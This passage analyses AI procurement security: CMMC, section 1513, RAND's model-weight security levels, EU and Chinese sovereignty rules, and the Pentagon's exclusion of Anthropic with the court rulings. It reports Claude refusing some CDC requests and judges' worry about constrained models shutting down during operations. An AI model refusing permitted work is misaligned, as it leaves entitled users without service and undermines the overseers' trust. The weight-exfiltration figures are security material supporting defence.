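The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department, suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) said that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of the defence industry. According to International Trade Insights, officials told contracting staff to remove outside-assessment requirements from new solicitations at once, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. The 110 requirements and the duty to report cyber incidents remain in force, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making,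 Suspended in a Day* (2026). The department now relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments, so the False Claims Act matters more.

A task force had 60 days to review the programme, and the Pentagon asked companies for comments. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said CMMC relied too heavily on assessments at a single point in time. The criticism is fair because a certificate lasts three years, but Level 2 self-assessments follow the same schedule. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

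The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, told the Pentagon that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". It has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but the inspector general's audits support its claim that self-assessment failed. Some contractors also opposed weakening the programme. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, wanted the Pentagon to label controlled information more consistently (Secureframe, 2026). Poor labelling leads main contractors to impose CMMC on subcontractors that never handle such information, so better labelling would cut costs while keeping outside checks.

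The suspension also penalized companies that had prepared early. They had paid for assessments that the Pentagon no longer required, while competitors that waited had saved the money. Both groups now have less reason to prepare early for future security requirements, including any for AI.

### Section 1513 and AI security

CMMC does little to protect the weights of a commercial AI model. Controlled unclassified information excludes material that a company keeps on its own systems and did not receive from the government or create for it. The weights of a model that a developer trains for the general market would therefore usually fall outside the definition, even if the Pentagon later buys access to the model.

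Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, then to add the framework to its procurement rules and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The covered technology includes model weights, source code, training data and software for evaluating a model's trustworthiness, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*.

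The framework must address insider threats, supply chains, tampering, theft and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, says it will give vendors a market incentive to build in security from the start. The Pentagon must weigh each requirement's costs against its benefits and consider whether security measures would slow progress in AI. Developers could use either obligation to argue for weaker requirements.

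The word "develop" could make section 1513 broader than FedRAMP, which mainly examines the service that agencies use. The Pentagon could apply the framework to the computers on which a developer trains its models. But its 2025 agreements with frontier developers were other transactions, so a new clause in the procurement rules would not automatically apply to similar agreements, and officials would have to negotiate it into each one. CMMC also exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, and developers may argue that a standard chatbot is such a product.

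Section 1513 creates no duty for a supplier until the Pentagon has written the framework and put it into contracts. A companion provision, section 1512, required the Pentagon to adopt a policy for its own AI security within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, and to report to Congress by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* said the report had to identify gaps in current practice and recommend any further powers the department needed. Both deadlines have passed. The first came four weeks before the Pentagon suspended Phase II of the programme that was supposed to implement the AI framework.

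### What stronger protection of weights would require

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a more specific standard in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels are based on the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

| RAND level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
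| 2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels in the two schemes do not correspond exactly, because CMMC's are based on the sensitivity of the information and RAND's on the strength of the attacker. The 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 would help against the attackers in RAND's first two levels, and CMMC Level 3 is aimed at some stronger attackers. But the requirements are general rules for protecting sensitive information, and model weights are an unusual target because they are a very large file that many processors must read constantly and that researchers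 want to experiment with.

To reach RAND's third level, a developer would have to store the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and give far fewer employees access to them. Researchers would use a restricted interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. The developer would also need a programme to detect insider threats, outside experts to test its defences by attacking them, and eventually hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while processors use them. Many of these changes would slow research, since staff could no longer copy a model to another cluster whenever they wanted to test an idea.

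The higher levels include physical limits on how fast data can leave the system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, it would take about three months, which gives the developer time to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 30 text answers of 4,000 characters every second. That rate might be enough for an isolated military installation, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

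RAND concluded that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Section 1513 would therefore work better if it required something close to the third level soon and set dates for the harder measures.

The Pentagon should not rely on developers to assess themselves. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so outside assessment is more practical for them than it was under CMMC, where tens of thousands of companies needed assessments and there were only a few hundred assessors. The Pentagon already has its own assessors for CMMC Level 3. With some additional AI expertise, they could annually inspect every frontier developer that sells to the department.

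## Cloud certification in Europe and approved lists in China

France and China both require public bodies to choose certain technology from approved lists, citing the danger of foreign interference. France certifies cloud services, and since 2022 it has refused certificates to providers under non-European control. China evaluates processors, operating systems and databases, and its list of approved processors omits Intel and AMD. US defence certification depends on what a contractor does to protect information, while approval in France and China also depends on where the supplier comes from. Both governments also want a bigger domestic technology industry, so they may keep a rule even if it does little for security.

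### SecNumCloud

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, created the SecNumCloud certificate in 2016. A 2022 revision added protection against foreign law, according to *SecNumCloud standard 3.2*, a guide by the French cloud company Cloud Temple. A certified provider must keep all customer and technical data in the EU and support the service with staff based there. Each non-European shareholder must hold less than 25% of the company, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank whose donors include American technology companies. Together, non-European shareholders may hold at most 39%.

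Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the duty applies to state bodies that host particularly sensitive data, such as legally protected secrets. These bodies must choose a service that prevents access by non-EU authorities, which in practice means a SecNumCloud service. ITIF's description of the certificate as mandatory for public procurement is therefore too broad. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* reports that a 2024 law put the duty into statute and that a decree of April 2026 made it enforceable for certain data.

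OUTSCALE, owned by the French software company Dassault Systèmes, was the first provider to qualify under the 2022 version. American companies themselves could not qualify, so some licensed their technology to French partners. Google works with the defence company Thales through S3NS, a Thales subsidiary that obtained the certificate in December 2025. Microsoft supplies Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini.

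These partnerships change how the American companies do business, because a French-controlled firm runs the data centres and decides who can enter them. The partnerships still depend on American software. If the US government forbade Google to supply updates, S3NS could keep running the version it had but would stop receiving new features and security fixes.

### The dispute over the EU certificate

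The EU began work on its own cloud certificate, EUCS, in December 2019. Later drafts had a top level, "High+", with requirements similar to France's. According to DIGITAL SME, an alliance of small European technology firms, providers would have had to store data in Europe to reach that level. ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme* reports that non-EU vendors would also have had to form joint ventures with European ones.

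The certificate was voluntary, but *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (Cullen International, 2026) notes that EU or national law can make such certificates compulsory. Governments that wanted to keep buying from Amazon or Microsoft therefore had reason to worry about the top level. *EU weert Amerikaanse cloud toch niet* (Hartholt, 2023) reported that several member states opposed the plan in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The Netherlands was a prominent critic and France the main supporter.

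In spring 2024, a new draft dropped the ownership and location requirements. European companies including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Airbus objected in a joint statement, *EUCS* (2024), which Global Security Mag published. DIGITAL SME also wanted the requirements back, arguing that they would protect sensitive data and encourage European providers to develop trustworthy services. France's data protection authority, CNIL, asked only for optional criteria on immunity from foreign law in *Cloud*, so that buyers with sensitive data could demand them and others could ignore them.

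One legal obstacle was that the EU's Cybersecurity Act provided for certificates that dealt with technical risks. Eurosmart, a digital security industry association, asked lawmakers to change this in *Enhancing the Cybersecurity Act to Finalise a Robust EUCS Scheme* (2025). The European Commission's January 2026 revision instead kept certification to technical criteria and excluded sovereignty requirements as far as possible, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission said that a separate cloud law would deal with sovereignty and that work on EUCS would then resume.

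Labelling security and ownership separately makes each label more useful. A single High+ label would have combined how well a provider defends its systems with who owns it. With separate labels, a hospital could buy a very secure American service for routine work, while a spy agency could require both strong security and European ownership.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the ownership requirement returned in the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation on cloud services, AI and data centres. It has four "Union assurance levels", and providers at each level must also meet the requirements of the levels below. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the main demands:

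| Level | Main demands | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to tell a foreign government about unexploited vulnerabilities | Yes |
| 2 | All operating staff in the EU; an EU cloud security certificate; measures against foreign access to data and foreign sanctions | Yes, if its safeguards satisfy an auditor |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, unless the Commission recognises the owner's home country | Only if the Commission recognises the United States |
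| 4 | EU ownership and control without exceptions, and effective control over all software components | No |

The demand about vulnerabilities would probably affect Chinese providers most. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, which could let state hackers exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it.

Almost every public body would have to buy at least level 1. Member states would assess which activities matter to public order, such as policing or the power supply, and which need a higher level. Providers would assess themselves for level 1. For the other levels they would choose and pay an outside auditor, as cloud companies do under FedRAMP. The proposal tries to limit the conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and by barring auditors from related consulting work for a year before and after the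 audit.

American technology companies and European campaigners for digital independence have both criticized the proposal. CCIA Europe, a trade association that includes Amazon and Google, objects in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) that the proposal shuts out trusted companies because of where they are headquartered. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo, because about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1 and level 2 leaves room for American companies. The two criticisms concern different parts of the market, so an American provider could lose the most sensitive contracts and still keep most of its government business.

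Under the proposal, authorities buying cloud services or AI systems would also give bids points for "Union added value", which covers strengthening the EU's digital supply chain, using EU technology, innovating in the EU and using hardware designed or made there. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and says the criterion should not decide the award.

However, fifteen points can be worth a lot of money. Suppose price counts for 60 points, the cheapest bid gets all of them, and other bids get points in inverse proportion to their price. A European bidder that earns all 15 added-value points then ties with an equally good foreign bidder that earns none, even if the European bid is a third more expensive. If price counts for 90 points, they tie when the European bid is 20% more expensive. An American company with European laboratories would earn some of the added-value points.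 Testing a model for dangerous capabilities would not earn a developer any of these points.

EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a November briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that several European organisations supported the proposal, while most of those calling it discriminatory were from outside the EU. The German industry association Bitkom welcomed the proposal but wanted the market kept open to trusted partners. Members of the Parliament said in November that the law should give Europe more control over essential technology and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

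### Foreign access and foreign control

The security argument starts with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities order a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Europe. Another American law lets intelligence agencies compel American companies to help them monitor foreigners abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French data to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened. The US government made much the same security argument about Kaspersky.

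Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting their files and keeping the keys. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model has to process the text of a prompt to answer it. Special processors can keep data encrypted in memory while the model runs, but the customer then has to trust the processor's manufacturer, which is usually American too.

A foreign government could also order a provider to cut off service. Three non-European companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Commission, so such an order could disrupt many public services at once. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court itself. European ownership protects against this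 danger better than any technical safeguard an American company could offer, although a European cloud that runs on American software would remain partly exposed.

European ownership does not guarantee that a cloud provider is competent. In 2021 a fire destroyed a data centre of the French company OVHcloud in Strasbourg, and some customers permanently lost their data. *Building Resilience*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, argues that the EUCS ownership requirements would have made customers less secure by removing leading foreign security technology. The objection is serious if European providers are weaker at defence. But Chinese hackers stole American officials' email from Microsoft in 2023, so buying from a large American provider does not guarantee security either. No public evidence shows whether SecNumCloud services suffer fewer breaches than comparable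 uncertified ones.

### Signs of protectionism in the European rules

The conditions for recognising a foreign country at level 3 are good evidence that the Commission has commercial aims too. Several concern security. For example, the country must protect personal data adequately and have no power to make a provider disrupt its service. But it must also keep its market open to European cloud companies and give them equal access to its public contracts. A country that poses no threat to European data could therefore fail to qualify because it favours its own cloud companies.

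The Commission openly names competitiveness as the law's first general objective, and notes that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. SecNumCloud had little chance of reversing that decline, because it covers a small part of the market in one country.

Bauer, Dugo and Pandya (2025), in *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice*, also from ECIPE, warn that the EU could miss out on more than €1.2 trillion in GDP by around 2030 if it is slow to adopt cloud services and AI in general. That figure is not an estimate of what ownership rules would cost. The Commission expects cheaper IT systems and faster purchasing to offset public authorities' costs. Its evidence also comes from a party to the dispute, since the Commission paid for the supporting study, which was done by a consortium under the consultancy Technopolis Group.

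The higher assurance levels could create a new security problem for frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly through their own services and American clouds. To serve a ministry at level 3, they would probably have to let a European-owned company run their models in its data centres. Each such arrangement would create another copy of the weights that could be stolen. The levels are mainly meant to protect the customer's data and keep the service running, so the developer would have to negotiate protection for its weights separately.

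### China's approved lists

China has been replacing foreign technology in government offices for years. In 2019 the Financial Times reported an order to remove foreign computers and software from state offices within three years. The Wall Street Journal later described a secret 2022 directive, known as Document 79, that required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter.

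The Chinese government has reasons to worry about security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign buyers and planted spying tools in it. Washington later used export controls to cut off Huawei's supplies, and it could do the same to other Chinese companies.

In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors, operating systems and databases. Under new purchasing guidelines, government bodies above the township level had to require such products. The list included 18 processors, all from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Phytium, and left out Microsoft's Windows.

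In outline, a company applies and hands over its design documents and source code. The evaluators consider how much of the design, development and production took place in China, which the Financial Times described as the most important criterion. The centre then publishes the names and ratings of the products that pass, and agencies write the requirement into their tenders.

An American chip company could hardly satisfy the main criterion without moving its engineering to China. It would also have good reason not to apply, because the security firm Recorded Future has identified the evaluation centre as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Handing over source code could help the ministry's hackers attack the company's other customers.

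For goods outside these lists, China uses a price preference. Its 2003 procurement law already required public bodies to buy domestic goods in most cases, but did not define them. Rules that took effect on January 1, 2026 define a domestic product as one made in China. Minimum shares of Chinese components are to follow for different products. When domestic and foreign products compete, officials deduct 20% from the domestic bid before comparing prices. A domestic bid of 125,000 yuan therefore ties with a foreign bid of 100,000 yuan, although the agency would still pay the full 125,000. Foreign companies can qualify for the preference by manufacturing in China.

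### AI chips and models in China

China extended the same approach to AI chips in 2025. Reuters reported in November that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In December the Financial Times reported that the government had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list for the first time. Officials had also discouraged private companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, relying more on political pressure than on purchasing power.

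For AI models, China relies mainly on regulation. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register their models. Under technical requirements published in 2024, companies that build on another firm's model must choose a registered one. Developers must also test their models on a sample of at least 1,000 questions and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The tests cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and political content, such as challenges to the socialist system.

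These rules affect a model's behaviour far more directly than the approved lists or SecNumCloud do, but they put no pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic because neither company offers its models in China.

### Effects on sales and security

American chipmakers' sales in China did not immediately collapse under the processor list. China's share of Intel's revenue rose from 27% in 2023 to 29% in 2024, and its share of AMD's rose from 15% to 24%. These figures are a poor guide to government purchases because they include chips for private buyers and for computers that Chinese factories export. But they suggest that state offices were a small part of the market or were replacing old machines slowly.

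Wider Chinese restrictions hurt individual suppliers much more. In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. It cited serious security problems but gave no details that Micron could have used to fix them. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop selling server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. The same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. American export controls caused much of that loss, so it does not measure the effect of Chinese purchasing rules.

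It is much harder to tell whether Chinese agencies became more secure. The evaluation centre publishes names and ratings but no test reports, and China does not publish figures on breaches of government systems. Domestic products should make it harder for the United States to cut off supplies or tamper with shipments, but they may not have fewer flaws. Hygon, one of the approved companies, developed its processors from a design that AMD licensed in 2016, and the approved operating systems build on Linux, an international project. A weakness in either could affect Chinese agencies as well as foreign users. The evaluation may push Chinese suppliers to improve, but they no longer have to compete with foreign rivals for these contracts.

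### The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement

The Agreement on Government Procurement is an optional treaty within the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members promise not to treat each other's suppliers worse than their own. This covers only contracts above certain values, and only the public bodies, goods and services each member has listed. The EU and the United States are members. China applied in 2007 but has not joined.

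The agreement has two exceptions that matter for security:

- **National security.** A member may take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests when it buys arms, or makes purchases indispensable for national security or defence. The words "it considers" leave much of the judgement to the government.
- **Public order.** A member may take measures necessary to protect public morals, order or safety. It may not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or to disguise a restriction on trade.

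The Commission relies on the public order exception for its cloud proposal. That exception suits a law that covers hospitals and water companies as well as defence, but using it is harder to justify because the EU would have to show that the measures are necessary. A challenger could point to the condition that foreign countries open their markets to European providers, which has no obvious connection to public order. ITIF (2022) argued that SecNumCloud already discriminated against foreign suppliers in breach of the agreement. France could answer that it requires the certificate for state secrets and similar data, where the case for an exception is strongest.

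Governments have hardly tested these arguments. The only WTO panel to rule under the 1994 version of the agreement decided in 2000 that the Korean body building an airport was not on Korea's list, so it did not consider the exceptions. Such disputes take years, and a victory changes only future purchases, so the excluded company gets neither the lost contract nor damages. The losing government can also block a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear new appeals since December 2019 and a ruling under appeal has no legal force. The United States did this after panels rejected its security defence of steel tariffs in 2022. It also has little interest in a narrow reading of the exceptions, since it might need them to defend its own ban on Huawei and its preference for American AI.

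Most of China's rules fall outside the WTO's procurement limits, because China has not joined the agreement and the WTO's general rules exempt goods that governments buy for their own use. The order to state-owned companies is more open to challenge, because China promised when it joined the WTO in 2001 that such companies would buy on commercial grounds alone. But a government that brought a case would have to prove the contents of the order, which is secret.

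### What domestic preference costs

The United States has the longest experience with a general preference of this kind. Under the Buy American Act of 1933, federal agencies outside defence usually add 20% or 30% to a foreign bid before comparing it with a domestic one. *The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira, Li and Motta, 2024) combines federal contract records with an economic model of trade to estimate what the law costs.

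They found that the preference for American finished goods had created up to 100,000 manufacturing jobs, each costing between $111,500 and $137,700. The law also sets a minimum share of American components, which the government has been raising. This stricter rule creates fewer jobs, and each costs between $154,000 and $237,800. The cost rises because manufacturers that had bought cheaper or better parts abroad have to replace them.

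The estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how easily companies can switch suppliers. They also cover manufactured goods, so they do not apply to cloud services or AI models. The finding about components is still relevant, because China is introducing minimum shares of Chinese parts and the EU proposes to award points for hardware designed or made in Europe. Few European companies make advanced AI processors, so a cloud provider that wanted those points might have to accept slower or more expensive machines.

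## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk and barred its products from military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike Kaspersky and Huawei, the company lost government business because of limits it had placed on its own product. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government was punishing the company for publicly criticizing it.

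### Anthropic's work for the government

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High authorization and the Pentagon's approval for use with controlled unclassified information. The next month the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

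Anthropic's contract terms forbade certain uses of Claude throughout this period. The terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

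Anthropic also builds limits into its models. It trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and adds filters to the commercial version that can block harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic does not have access to the scores.

### The "any lawful use" term

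In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. GSA drew up a separate clause for civilian purchases of language models.

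Under this term, the developer no longer decides which lawful uses are too dangerous. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An official would need hours to trace one person's movements through the records, but an AI model could build profiles of millions of people. That might be legal and still count as mass surveillance under Anthropic's policy. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite that policy.

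Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Both reasons concern the limits of the product. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that selling Claude without the restrictions would contradict the company's founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

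Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

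### The orders and designations

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

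Taken literally, Hegseth's restriction meant that a defence contractor could not use Claude even for its customer service chatbot, as the court pointed out in the March decision reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Part B of Section 889 similarly makes contractors choose between Huawei equipment and government contracts, but Congress passed that rule. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's restriction.

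The Pentagon wrote its risk analysis, a four-page memorandum from Michael dated March 2, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

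### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a technology supplier without the usual debarment procedure.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology, including the data on it |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
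| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or other manipulation |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
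| Court review | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 4713 is part of the same 2018 law that Homeland Security used against DeepSeek, but it lets an agency head act on the agency's own purchases without a council's recommendation.

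Neither designation had much precedent. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, called section 4713 rarely used, and Lawfare identified only one publicly reported earlier use of the 2018 act, in September 2025. The government had never applied the section 3252 label to an American company.

*Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war in its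 *Order* (2026). After these rulings, contractors could use Claude in their commercial work but not on Pentagon contracts for covered systems, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused section 3252. She did not think Anthropic had made its case that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

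To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael gave several reasons why the risk had grown, including Anthropic's insistence on its terms, but he also complained that the company had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the statements.

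The government's lawyers argued that a quiet refusal would have led to the same designation. Lin found this implausible because Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years while officials praised its work and raised its clearances. She also pointed to a filing in which the government said Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was the real fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting the "any lawful use" term.

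Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic a chance to respond before labelling it a national security risk. The company learned the factual basis for the label only after it sued, and could have corrected a basic error in it. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government did not dispute this, and argued in court instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

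Lin also held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one of them. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any. Lin stressed, however, that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

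### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the law. He relied on Anthropic's own statements that it builds limits into Claude to prevent certain tasks. These limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

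The two courts viewed these incidents differently. Lin examined a 2025 case in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Lin saw no sign of sabotage in either incident, whereas Katsas considered it enough that they made Claude's future performance uncertain.

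This difference comes partly from how each judge read the statute. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that section 4713 does not require a hostile motive. They read "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, so the question became "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, an American technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, considers the ruling a troubling precedent for contractors.

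The majority rejected the retaliation claim because Anthropic had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, and the Pentagon could exclude it for that reason. The judges also found no breach of due process, because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and let the company contest it. The Pentagon had answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration by June 4, three months after the exclusion took effect.

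Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding from the text and history of the 2018 act that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's statements point to threats other than those the majority had in mind.

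Henderson's reading fits the wording better. In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which suggests that it means similar kinds of interference. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the 2010 law said "an adversary". But that change mainly widens who the law covers, and does not show that Congress also meant to cover open disagreement over a contract.

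Because the statutes are worded differently, both rulings on them could be right. The findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same people, statements and week of events. The government has appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expected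 the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### How far the Pentagon can rely on Claude

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military system has to work when commanders need it, and that a developer with strong views about how the military uses its model makes this less certain. Katsas cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction, but an officer facing an incoming missile could not wait for an answer.

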